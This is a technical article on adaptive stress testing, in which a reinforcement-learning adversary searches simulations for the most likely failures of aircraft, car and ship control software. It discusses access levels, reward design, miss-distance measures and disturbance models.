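# Adaptive stress testing of learned systems with and without access to internal state

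## What adaptive stress testing is and what "internal state" means

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding how an automated system, such as an aircraft's collision warning software or a car's driving software, is most likely to fail. Engineers run the system in a computer simulation, where a learning algorithm controls everything that would otherwise be left to chance, such as wind, sensor errors and the movements of pedestrians. Over many runs, the algorithm learns which sequences of these events end in an accident and searches for the most likely one according to a probability model. Some versions of the algorithm read the simulation's internal variables at every step, while others use only a few numbers that the simulation returns. Much of the research since the method appeared in 2015 has gone into making the second approach possible.

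### Why random simulation seldom meets a failure

Adaptive stress testing is meant for the late stages of a project, when the obvious faults are gone. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that testing gets hard at that point because failures of a mature system can be extremely rare, and because each failure is a sequence of events, so the number of possible sequences grows combinatorially with the length of a run.

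The simplest way to look for accidents is direct Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random events from a model of the real environment, runs the simulation, and checks for an accident. Suppose an accident needs a one-in-ten gust of wind at each of eight successive steps, and the gusts are independent. Random runs will then produce it about once in a hundred million tries. A million runs without an accident don't improve the next million, because the sampler doesn't use near misses to guide later runs.

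In aviation, a near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In September 2015 Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, cited 1.5 million simulated encounters in which a new warning system cut the probability of such an event to about 0.28% of what it would be with no system. That many runs are enough to compare two systems, but they wrote that collecting a useful set of the remaining near collisions in the same way would take an extremely large number of simulations.

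Finding a failure is not enough. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains a thorough search can almost always find one. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. An engineer learns very little from such a failure, so AST uses a probability model.

### The parts of the search

The *system under test* is the controller, vehicle software or model whose failures the engineers want to find. A *simulator* runs the system together with the *environment* it interacts with. A *disturbance* is anything random in the environment that the search may set, and the *disturbance model* is the probability distribution of disturbances in real operation. Engineers write that model from expert knowledge or fit it to data. A *path* is one simulated run, given by its starting condition and its sequence of disturbances.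 It counts as a failure if it ends in one of a chosen set of bad states, such as a car touching a pedestrian.

In each step of a run, the system under test receives an observation of the environment, such as a radar reading, and responds with an action, such as braking. The environment then changes, depending on that action and on the disturbance, and produces the next observation. Both the system and the environment may carry state from one step to the next. Lee and colleagues write $\mu$ for the system's state and $z$ for the environment's, and combine the two into the simulator state $s = [\mu, z]$.

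In writing on AST, "internal state" usually means this stacked $s$. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) defines it as the internal variables "that fully define the simulation". These include the positions and speeds of everything in the scene, as well as less visible variables, such as a tracking filter's running estimate of where a pedestrian is. Together, $s$ and the coming disturbances determine the rest of the run.

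AST models its search over disturbances as a *Markov decision process*, a standard description of step-by-step decisions. The process has states, actions, a rule for how the next state follows from the current state and action, and a numerical reward after each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of algorithms that improve a policy by trial and error to increase the total reward.

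In AST the state is the simulator state, the action is the disturbance, and the transition rule is the simulator itself, advanced by one step. The reward favours runs that end in failure and disturbances that the model calls likely. The algorithm that chooses the disturbances is the *solver*, and it acts as an adversary of the system under test: it makes the surroundings as difficult as it can. It has no hand in the tested system's own decisions. A pedestrian may step out at an awkward moment, but the car's software still decides whether to brake. (Some papers call the disturbances "environment actions", which is easy to confuse with the actions of the car.)

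### Three tasks that sound alike

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be a whole sequence of disturbances, $f(\mathbf{x})$ the resulting run, and $\psi$ the set of runs that satisfy the safety requirement. Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals a tester might have.

*Falsification* asks for any $\mathbf{x}$ with $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$, that is, any run that breaks the requirement, however far-fetched. *Most likely failure analysis* asks for the failing run with the highest probability density under the disturbance model:

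$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

*Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system fails overall, which is the total probability of all failing runs together:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failing run and 0 for any other, so its average over runs drawn from the disturbance model is the share of those runs that fail.

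AST is built for the second task, finding the most likely failure, though it has to find some failure first. Many falsification tools instead look for the run that violates the requirement by the widest margin. AST as Lee and colleagues set it up ranks collisions only by likelihood, so once the search has found one, all remaining effort goes into finding a likelier one.

Readers tend to misunderstand the third task. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) notes that the most likely failure gives a bound, because every other failure is at most as likely. This bounds the probability of each individual failure, but not the total probability of failure. Suppose a simulator has discrete outcomes, its most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion, and a million other failures are each half as likely. The system then fails about once in 2,000 runs.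 The bound also holds only if the solver has found the most likely failure, and the paper warns that AST can settle on a local maximum. With continuous disturbances such as accelerations, $p(\mathbf{x})$ is a density, so it can be used to rank two paths but can't be read as a frequency.

### From aircraft to cars and ships

The 2015 work came out of a certification problem. Large transport aircraft carried a collision avoidance system called TCAS, in operation since 1993, and the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing a successor, ACAS X. The agency gave Lee and colleagues a prototype as an official binary, a compiled program with its source code hidden. They could reset the program and advance it one step at a time. They knew it kept an internal state between steps but could not read it. The first version of AST therefore had to work without that state, and used a tree search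 that steered the simulation through its random number generator.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), presented at a conference on intelligent vehicles in 2018, extended the method to cars. It kept the tree search and added a second solver, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network took variables from inside the simulation as input at every step. The original method had not read internal state, and by 2019 Koren and Kochenderfer called this dependence on internal state "an undesirable relaxation of the black-box simulator assumption".

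*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) later applied the method to software that plans an aircraft's route from a list of waypoints. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, November 2026) applied it to ships, with a solver that steers several other vessels toward one equipped with collision avoidance. Their definitions of the simulator, the disturbances and the three tasks are still essentially those given above.

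### Two questions about access

The term "black box" appears in nearly every paper on AST. It can mean that the *tester* has no access to the tested system's source code or, for a neural network, its weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes from an input), or that the *solver* has no access to the simulator's state during a run.

The literature blurs the two meanings of "internal state". Koren and Kochenderfer object in the abstract of their 2019 paper that an earlier solver required "analyzing the internal state of the system". The body of the paper makes clear that they mean the state of the simulation, not the code of the driving software.

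Access to the simulator's state is separate from access to the network's weights. In a standard control exercise that Koren and colleagues recast as an AST problem, a neural network pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A solver could read all four values at every step without access to any of the network's weights. An engineer could also have every weight but have to test the network in someone else's simulator, which exposes none of its state.

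The table below sorts the levels of access by how much is visible. The *miss distance* measures how close a run without a failure came to one, and a *seed* is an integer that determines what a random number generator will draw.

| Level of access | What the tester has of the tested system | What the solver has of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Inputs and outputs only, as with a compiled binary | It supplies a seed or a disturbance and gets back the disturbance's likelihood, whether a failure occurred, the miss distance and whether the run has ended |
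| Grey box | Some of the internals, or an incomplete description of them | The same returned values, plus part of the state, such as the positions of nearby ships |
| White box | A full description: source code, weights and activations, or a formal model open to mathematical analysis | The complete simulator state at every step |

Papers draw the line between black-box and grey-box in different places, so the labels in any given paper need checking. Moss and colleagues call a simulator grey-box if it returns the four values in the table's first row, but they treat the tested system as strictly black-box. The documentation of AdaStress, a software package for AST hosted on JuliaHub, uses "black-box" for a simulation in which the solver only sets a seed, and "gray-box" for one in which the solver draws the random variables. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*,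 Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) let the solver set accelerations and sensor noise directly, but still use the term "black box" because the solver has access only to the starting conditions and its own past choices.

A useful simulator cannot be a complete black box, though, because the search needs to know how likely each disturbance was, and that probability has to come from the environment. This is why Moss and colleagues say that the environment may have to be a white box even when the tested system is not.

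AST as Lee and colleagues designed it requires no access to the inside of the tested system. White-box access to that system matters mainly for other methods, such as formal verification, which aims to prove that no failure exists. Corso and colleagues observe that a network with millions or billions of weights is generally too large for such proofs, so testers treat it as a black box even when they have all its weights.

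The two kinds of access overlap because the simulator state includes the tested system's memory. If that system is a sealed program that keeps a memory between steps, as the ACAS X binary did, the solver can't get the complete state, even if the rest of the simulator is open. A controller without memory doesn't cause this problem. The ship simulation of Sitorus and colleagues has the problem many times over, because it joins separately compiled models of the hull, rudder, machinery and other parts, and the maker of each model can hide its internals to protect intellectual property. When part of the state is hidden, the solver's observations may fit several different states. This is called a *partially observable* Markov decision process, and the usual remedy is to choose disturbances based on the history of the run instead of the latest observation alone.

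### The crosswalk simulation

Several comparisons of solvers with and without access to state use the same small traffic scene. Koren and colleagues introduced it in the first application of adaptive stress testing to cars, and they say they deliberately chose the simplest representative scenario. One car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a two-lane neighbourhood road with no other traffic. Its desired speed is 25 miles per hour, or 11.17 m/s. In two variants, a pedestrian starts either 2 or 4 metres short of the middle of the car's lane and walks toward the middle at 1.4 m/s. A third variant adds a second pedestrian, who comes from the opposite side. Any collision between the car and a pedestrian is a failure.

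At each step the solver sets six values per pedestrian:

- the pedestrian's acceleration along the road and across it (two values);
- the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's velocity, in the same two directions;
- the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's position, again in two directions.

The disturbance model gives each of the six variables a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with variances of 0.01 for lateral acceleration and 0.1 for longitudinal acceleration and for the noise. Because the mean acceleration is zero, an average pedestrian keeps the same speed and direction. The paper acknowledges that real pedestrians would react to the car, and leaves a better model to future work. Even this simplified problem has a large search space, since a path with one pedestrian and 50 steps consists of 300 numbers.

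In each step, the pedestrian moves first. The sensors then report the pedestrian's position and velocity with the chosen errors added, and a tracking filter smooths the reports. The driver, a set of fixed rules, sets the car's acceleration from the smoothed values. The rules are a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead at a safe distance. They treat the closest pedestrian in the road as the car ahead, which makes the car stop at the crossing.

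The car ignores anyone still on the pavement, so it may react too late to a person who comes quickly off the curb. Koren and colleagues say that this "is not a safe model"; they wanted to show that AST can bring out bad behaviour. The scene is therefore a fair test of whether a solver can find a weakness its users already know about. It is much weaker evidence that a solver can find faults in mature systems, where nobody has located the remaining ones yet.

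The starting conditions vary from paper to paper. In 2019 Koren and Kochenderfer drew them at random, with the car between 26.25 and 43.75 metres away and travelling at 8.34 to 13.96 m/s. Their 2020 paper used three fixed levels of difficulty. In the easy level, the pedestrian starts 4 metres back and a run lasts 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The medium level moves the pedestrian back to 6 metres. The hard level also uses 6 metres but divides the same five seconds into 100 steps, which doubles the number of choices. Only the medium and hard levels resemble the problem AST is meant for, because a collision there requires unlikely disturbances. In the easy level, the car hits a pedestrian who follows the average behaviour in the disturbance model.

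The 2018 neural solver took four numbers per pedestrian as input, giving position and velocity relative to the car in two directions. The rest of the run depends on both the pedestrian's true position and the tracking filter's current estimate of it, and four numbers cannot hold both. By the strict definition, then, even the solver that "reads the state" in this simulation receives only part of it.

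## How the search is rewarded for finding likely failures

A complete run at the crosswalk either ends in a collision or doesn't, and the disturbance model gives its path a probability density. A reinforcement learning solver can't use the outcome and density directly, because it learns from a reward at each step. The reward function converts them into step-by-step rewards, and seemingly minor choices in its design can change which failure the search returns.

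### From a constrained problem to a sum

Write $x_t$ for the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ for the simulator state, $E$ for the set of failure states and $T$ for the step at which the run ends. Lee and colleagues write the most likely failure problem in terms of single steps:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

Multiplying the densities assumes that each disturbance depends on the current state but is otherwise independent of earlier ones. The reward that goes with this problem is

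$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, zero or more, and $d$ is the miss distance. A whole run therefore scores

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if it fails} \\ -d & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

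The reward uses logarithms because the solver adds rewards across steps, while a path's probability density is the product of the densities at each step, and the log of a product is the sum of the logs. The logarithm is also strictly increasing, so a path with a higher density always has a higher log-density. Two failing paths receive the same bonus, so the likelier one has the higher total reward.

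The published proof is less precise than the result. Lee and colleagues cite "the convexity of the logarithm function" to turn the sum of logs back into a product, but the logarithm is concave, and the argument needs only that it increases. Their last line also replaces the sum with the product while leaving $R_E$ and $d$ unchanged. This doesn't affect the order of two failing paths, but it can reverse the order of a failing path and a safe one.

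Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below 1. Lee and colleagues set the factor to 1, so that a disturbance carries the same penalty whenever it happens. In the crosswalk paper, Koren and colleagues used 0.99 for their neural network solver. After 50 steps, that shrinks a reward to about 60% of its original size, so an unusual movement just before the impact carries a smaller penalty than the same movement at the start.

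### How large the failure bonus must be

For example, one path might have a probability of one in a million and end in failure, while another has a probability of one half and ends safely, missing failure by a distance of 5.

| Path | Log-probability | Miss distance | Score with a bonus of 0 | Score with a bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in failure | −13.8 | none | −13.8 | −3.8 |
| Stays safe | −0.7 | 5 | −5.7 | −5.7 |

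Without a bonus the safe run scores higher, and a solver that maximises this reward will avoid the failure it was meant to find. With a bonus of 10 the failure wins. The two scores cross at about 8.1. (The last line of the proof, which adds the bare probability instead of its log, would give the failing path 0.000001 and the safe path −4.5. It would put the failure first even without a bonus, so it can't be equal to the line above it.)

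In general, let $F^*$ be the most likely failing path, $N$ any safe path and $P$ the density of a whole path. $F^*$ has the highest score of all when

$$R_E > \log P(N) - d(N) - \log P(F^*) \quad \text{for every safe path } N.$$

Nobody knows $\log P(F^*)$ before the search, so an engineer has to guess how unlikely the failure might be and add a margin to the bonus. The bonus in effect sets a floor on likelihood, and any failure below the floor scores worse than the best safe run. The search only needs the most likely failure to score highest, so the bonus doesn't have to make every failing path outscore every safe one. No finite bonus could do that with Gaussian disturbances, because a failing path can be arbitrarily unlikely.

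Real likelihoods can be very small. Two of the near mid-air collisions that Lee and colleagues describe have densities of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, with natural logs of −39.8 and −37.3. Their tree search returns the highest-scoring path whether or not it contains a near collision. When it doesn't, they write, either no near collision was reachable from that starting point or the search missed it. If the bonus for reaching a near collision were too small, the search could also have found one but scored a safe run higher.

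The papers on cars write the same idea with a penalty instead of a bonus. In their 2020 formulation, Koren and colleagues use

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at a failure} \\ -\alpha - \beta f(s) & \text{if time runs out without one} \\ -g(a) - \eta h(s) & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the disturbance, $g$ measures how unlikely it is, and $f$ and $h$ are optional hints such as the distance to the pedestrian. This is Lee's reward with $R_E$ subtracted from both endings. Every run ends once, so the subtraction lowers all scores equally and changes no ranking. The large constant $\alpha$ does the work of the bonus.

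Some signs in the 2020 paper are misprinted. For the crosswalk, it lists $\alpha = -1 \times 10^5$ and $\beta = -1 \times 10^4$, which in this formula would reward the solver with 100,000 for not causing a crash, plus 10,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian. The paper also recommends making $g$ proportional to the log-probability, but the formula subtracts $g$, which would reward unlikely disturbances. In the group's software, AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.rewards.example_av_reward*, the reward for not causing a crash is −100,000 minus 10,000 times the distance.

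An infinite penalty is a problem for the many solvers that average scores over many runs, because a single one would make the average minus infinity, whatever the other runs scored. The 2020 paper does list $\alpha = \infty$ for the aircraft problem, but for the crosswalk, Koren and colleagues chose a finite penalty of −10,000 minus 1,000 times the distance. This is large enough, since the likelihood terms of a typical 100-step run there add up to only about −120.

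A very large penalty can steer a neural-network solver towards unlikely failures. The solver samples disturbances from a distribution it has learned, and training raises its average score over many samples. With a penalty of 10,000 for each run without a crash, a policy that fails to cause a crash in one run out of a hundred loses 100 points on average. Because the reward uses log-probabilities, a path that is $e^{100}$ times less likely also scores 100 points lower. The reward therefore favours a policy that crashes the car every time by an implausible path over one that does so 99 times out of 100 by a plausible path.

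*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, in a test of a commercial driving planner, a small $\alpha$ "improved log-probability while shrinking failure rate", as expected if $\alpha$ is the penalty for a safe run. In the same test, DiFS, a competing method that trains a generative model to produce failures, consistently found the most likely ones. Even if a reward ranks failures correctly, the solver may not find the most likely ones.

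### Densities and the length of a run

In their ship paper, Sitorus and colleagues explain Lee's reward by saying that likely disturbances have probabilities near one, so their logarithms are near zero. This holds for probabilities, but a probability density can exceed one, which makes its logarithm positive.

Under the crosswalk's Gaussian model, with the variances given earlier, the six values for one pedestrian have a joint log-density of about +2.55 when all of them are at their average of zero. Lee's reward would therefore give the solver 2.55 points for every step in which nothing unusual happens. A crash at step 30 of 50 would lose it up to 51 points, so it would score higher by delaying the crash. If only the units change, from metres to centimetres, each of the six densities falls by a factor of 100, an uneventful step scores about −25, and the solver scores higher by crashing early.

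Subtracting the log-density of the average disturbance at each step solves the problem of units, because a step with the average disturbance then scores zero whatever the units. Comparing log-probabilities with those from random testing can still be misleading. In the test of the commercial planner, the log-probability of a random run without a collision covers the whole simulation, while that of a failure found by AST covers only the steps up to the collision. The failure can therefore look more likely just because its sum includes fewer steps.

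The two aircraft densities have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues treat the density as an unnormalised measure of how likely an encounter is. They call the encounter at $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$ operationally very unlikely because one aircraft turns hard while the other happens to be descending fast, yet its density is twelve times that of the other encounter. The comparison means little because one near collision happens at 48 seconds and the other at 36, so the two densities are products of different numbers of factors.

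### Measuring a near miss

Until the solver causes its first failure, it relies mainly on the miss distance. Without it, the rewards for safe runs would differ only by likelihood, and the solver would favor the most likely run. Lee and colleagues let the user define the miss distance and say that a good definition can greatly speed up the search. If no measure is available, they substitute a large constant penalty, which makes failures much harder to find.

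For aircraft, the reward uses the straight-line distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. This distance only roughly matches the definition of a near mid-air collision. Two aircraft 490 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically are in a near mid-air collision, even though the straight-line distance between them is 498 feet. An aircraft passing 110 feet directly above another is not. A solver guided by this distance may therefore spend effort on safe encounters like the second one instead of on more likely collisions.

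Units also matter because the score adds a distance to a logarithm. In feet, a safe encounter's miss distance is at least 100, and that alone may outweigh the difference in log-likelihood between a safe path and a failing one. In nautical miles, the same 100 feet is 0.016, so the bonus has to outweigh that difference.

In the crosswalk scenario, Koren and colleagues measure the distance between car and pedestrian at the end of the run, not at their closest point. They report that this speeds convergence because it draws the pedestrian toward the car early in training. But if the car misses the pedestrian by ten centimetres and drives on, it is far away when the run ends, so the solver receives a poor score for a near miss. Sitorus and colleagues use both measures for ships. They score a run without a failure on the final separation. If a target ship can no longer intercept, they score it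 during the run on the closest it has come.

A more systematic choice is *robustness*, which comes from temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on signals that change over time. Corso and colleagues describe it in their survey as the degree to which a run satisfies a requirement. It is large for a run that stays well clear of a violation, small for a near miss and negative for a failure. For near mid-air collisions, with the horizontal distance $d_h$ and the vertical distance $d_v$ in feet, the robustness is

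$$\rho = \min_t \; \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

The aircraft passing 110 feet overhead now scores +10 and the pair at 490 and 90 feet scores −10, which is the right order. However, the survey notes that robustness can be non-smooth, so a small change in the disturbances can abruptly change which part of the formula matters, and that variables with large values can dominate the score. Rescaling the variables helps, but the tester may not know their ranges in advance.

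Corso and colleagues also give two ways of combining a cost $c(\mathbf{x})$ of this kind with likelihood. One is piecewise, using $c(\mathbf{x})$ while the run is safe and $-p(\mathbf{x})$ once it fails. The other minimises $c(\mathbf{x}) - \lambda p(\mathbf{x})$ throughout, where the user picks the weight $\lambda$. According to Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, the piecewise form is the ideal but the weighted one may be easier to optimise. However, a severe, unlikely failure can score better than a mild, likelier one under the weighted form.

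Both forms are also nearly flat at densities around $10^{-17}$, so two failures can differ tenfold in likelihood while their costs differ only in the seventeenth decimal place. Lee's logarithm avoids this. It also suits a solver that works step by step, because the solver can score each disturbance before the run ends in failure or success.

### The Mahalanobis shortcut

The papers on cars often replace the log-density with a simpler quantity. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a disturbance lies from the average one, in standard deviations, taking all of its components together:

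$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average disturbance and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which holds the variances. For a Gaussian model the exact log-density is

$$\log p(x) = C - \tfrac{1}{2} M(x)^2,$$

with a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on the disturbance. The log-density falls with the square of $M$. The crosswalk paper uses $-\log(1+M)$ at each step instead, and the example code in AST Toolbox uses $-M$.

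This does not change the ranking for a single step, since all three quantities fall as $M$ grows, but the ranking can be wrong when the solver adds up several steps. The table compares the penalty for one shock of three standard deviations, followed by two steps at the average, with the penalty for three disturbances of 1.2 standard deviations each. A lower penalty is better for the solver.

| Disturbances in three steps | Exact Gaussian cost, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum M^2$ | Cost as $\sum M$ | Cost as $\sum \log(1+M)$ |
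|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 4.50 | 3.0 | 1.39 |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 2.16 | 3.6 | 2.37 |

Under the Gaussian model, the three moderate disturbances are about ten times as likely as the single shock, but both shortcuts rank the shock as more likely. The logarithmic version is more distorted. It penalizes three disturbances of 1.2 standard deviations as much as a single shock of about 9.6, although that larger shock is roughly $10^{19}$ times less likely under the Gaussian model.

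A search that uses these rewards therefore favors failures with a few large deviations, such as a pedestrian who lunges once, over failures in which small deviations build up. It can still find real failures, and the one it returns may be the most likely, but the reward no longer ensures that the most likely failure has the highest score. This also makes solvers harder to compare. Koren and colleagues compare theirs by the likelihood of the final collision, and a solver could do badly on that measure because it did well on the reward.

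The fix is simple for a Gaussian model. AST Toolbox computes $M^2$ and takes its square root in the last line, so removing the root and halving the result would restore the correct order.

### What the disturbance model decides

Even an exact log-density is a poor measure of how likely a failure is if the underlying distribution is inaccurate. Koren and colleagues write in 2020 that AST "requires accurate models of all actors in the scenario". This requirement is demanding, since the most likely failure under one model may rank much lower under another.

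In the crosswalk model, the likelihood of a pedestrian's movement depends heavily on the variances the modeller chooses. A sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s² is five standard deviations from the mean when the variance is 0.01, and it lowers the log-likelihood by 12.5. With a variance of 0.1, which the model uses in the other direction, the same acceleration lowers it by 1.25. The choice between these variances therefore changes the likelihood of a single step by a factor of about 77,000. Koren and colleagues chose the variances so that pedestrians would cross the street with some lateral movement, and they don't claim to have measured them.

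The assumption that disturbances are independent from step to step matters just as much. Suppose a badly calibrated sensor reports every position two standard deviations too far to one side. An independent Gaussian noise model gives that error a penalty of 2 points at each step, or 100 points over a five-second run of 50 steps. Dividing the same five seconds into 100 steps raises the penalty to 200. A model that drew the offset once per run would give a total penalty of 2 points. A search that assumes independent noise will therefore rank failures caused by a lasting sensor fault far too low, although such faults are common in real equipment.

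The likelihoods in the aircraft work are better supported by data. Lee and colleagues took the starting positions and the pilots' intended commands from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to a large body of radar data from US airspace. But the simulated pilot keeps following the original commands for five seconds after an alert, and the model generates those commands without regard to the alert. The search therefore found near collisions in which a pilot first manoeuvres against the instruction and then obeys it. Lee and colleagues note that pilots don't normally fly like that.

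Sitorus and colleagues do not use a learned model of how ships move. Their solver picks up to five intermediate waypoints for each of two target ships. A failure scores 0, and a run without one receives a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the final separation. During the run, the reward penalises sharp changes in the angle at which successive waypoints are placed, using the log of a bell curve centred on no change. It also rewards each target ship for steering toward an interception. The interception reward dominates early in the run and the smoothness penalty dominates later. This is a reasonable way to get ship tracks that look plausible, but the bell curve describes a preference for smooth routes and was not estimated from traffic. The search therefore finds collisions on smooth routes, but its score can't be used to estimate how often ships would sail them.

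### Unavoidable crashes and repeated failures

A common complaint about AST is that the failures it finds are valid but useless. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tends to return crashes the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary vehicle, and to return the same kind of crash repeatedly.

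Both complaints follow from the reward. It has no term for fault, so if a collision is most likely when the car stops and the pedestrian keeps walking, the search is correct to return that failure. One path also scores highest, so a solver that has found a good failure gains most by making small improvements to it. Corso and colleagues keep the search and change the reward in a different way to address each complaint.

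For unavoidable crashes they use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them, and that assigns blame when someone doesn't. RSS computes a minimum safe distance from speeds, reaction time and braking. With no reaction delay, as in their experiment, a vehicle at speed $v_1$ following something at speed $v_2$ in the same direction needs

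$$d_{\text{safe}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{v_1^2}{2b_1} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_2}\right),$$

where $b_1$ is the braking required of the follower and $b_2$ the hardest braking of the one in front. They set $b_1$ to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, so a car at 11.17 m/s needs about 9 metres to stop for something with no speed along the road. RSS also has a sideways safe distance. A situation is dangerous when both distances are too short, and from then on the rules prescribe a proper response, such as braking at a minimum rate.

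Let $f_{\text{imp}}$ be the share of time steps in which the car's response was improper. Under the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if $f_{\text{imp}}$ exceeds a threshold, and $f_{\text{imp}}$ replaces the distance in the end-of-run penalty. As printed, the penalty is $-\alpha - \beta f_{\text{imp}}$, which would penalize the solver for causing improper driving. The sign is probably another mistake, given the assumption in the accompanying text that improper driving makes a collision more likely.

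They tested this on the crosswalk with one pedestrian by training a neural network solver with each reward and sampling 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each solver. Under the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example it slows down, and the pedestrian walks into its side. Under the RSS reward, every recorded collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the time steps. Sensor noise caused one of these collisions, in which the car never stops for a pedestrian who steps out in front of it, and an engineer can address that problem. The RSS reward only counts collisions with improper driving, so these figures are less impressive than they look, but the experiment shows that the solver could still find many such collisions.

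The remedy for repetition pays the solver for new failures. It cuts each path into $n$ segments, takes the centre $c^i$ of each and defines the dissimilarity of two paths as the average distance between matching centres:

$$D(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert.$$

The reward for a failure is then $\gamma$ times its average dissimilarity to the best failures found so far, where the user sets the weight $\gamma$.

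The test scene had two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian on each side of the crossing. A failure occurred when a car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. Corso and colleagues ran a tree search for the same number of iterations with each reward and asked for 25 failures.

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
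| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The failures are more varied, and ten of the 25 now point to possible faults in the driving software. The other fifteen still don't, partly because the definition of failure includes a pedestrian brushing past a stopped car. The paper leaves combining the two remedies to future work.

Each extra metre of average dissimilarity adds $\gamma$ points to the reward. The solver can use these points to offset the penalty for less likely disturbances, so the 25 failures are no longer the 25 most likely. Both the dissimilarity reward and the RSS reward need positions, and RSS also needs speeds. A black-box simulator can't supply either. The solver still doesn't need to see the simulator's state, but whoever computes the reward needs to see part of it.

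There are other ways to exclude unavoidable crashes. According to the survey by Corso and colleagues, Qin and colleagues (2019) penalise disturbances that make other drivers break traffic law. Differential testing looks for scenarios in which the tested system fails but a baseline system does not.

Newer tools other than AST have the same problem. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a pair of language models to write crash scenarios for a driving simulator, then counts how many of the crashes were avoidable. A crash counts as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. The method had the highest rate of those compared, but on average only 60% of its crashes were avoidable by this test, with 40% in one test set-up and 80% in the other. The test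 is also generous, because a car may have had room two seconds before the impact but no reason yet to use it. Ghazal and colleagues call the measure weak evidence of a correctable fault.

### When there is no disturbance model

So far the solver has had at least a rough distribution to use. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) covers a case without one. The solver controls the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car on a three-lane highway. At each step, each vehicle can change lane to the left or right, speed up, brake or carry on, which gives 390,625 combinations. A Mahalanobis distance has no obvious meaning for "change lane left", and multiplying separate probabilities for the eight vehicles would be wrong because drivers react to one another.

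They replace likelihood with human judgement of danger. People label states from simulated runs as dangerous or not, and a Bayesian neural network, which also reports how unsure it is, learns to predict the labels. Its input consists of the tested car's observation and action together with the actions of the surrounding vehicles, so the method needs the car software's inputs and outputs but nothing from inside it. For each new state they run the network several times and take the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of its predictions. While a run continues, the solver earns

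$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s),$$

where $h(s)$ is a hand-made hint based on the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\beta$ brings the two parts to a similar scale. (As printed, a wider gap earns more, which is presumably another sign slip.) A failure earns 0 and a run without one earns minus infinity.

The variance is meant to shift weight from the network to the hint when the network is unsure. But predictions between 0 and 1 never have a variance above 0.25, so the network keeps at least three quarters of the weight even when its predictions are evenly split between 0 and 1.

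Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried a definition of danger that needs no human labels. The tested car's software assigns a value to each action it could take, and a state counts as critical when the best action is worth much more than the average one. This definition requires access to values inside the tested system, and it flags some safe states as critical and misses some dangerous ones. A car boxed in by traffic at a safe distance has one good option and several terrible ones, so the state counts as critical. Just before an unavoidable crash, all options are equally bad, so the state doesn't count.

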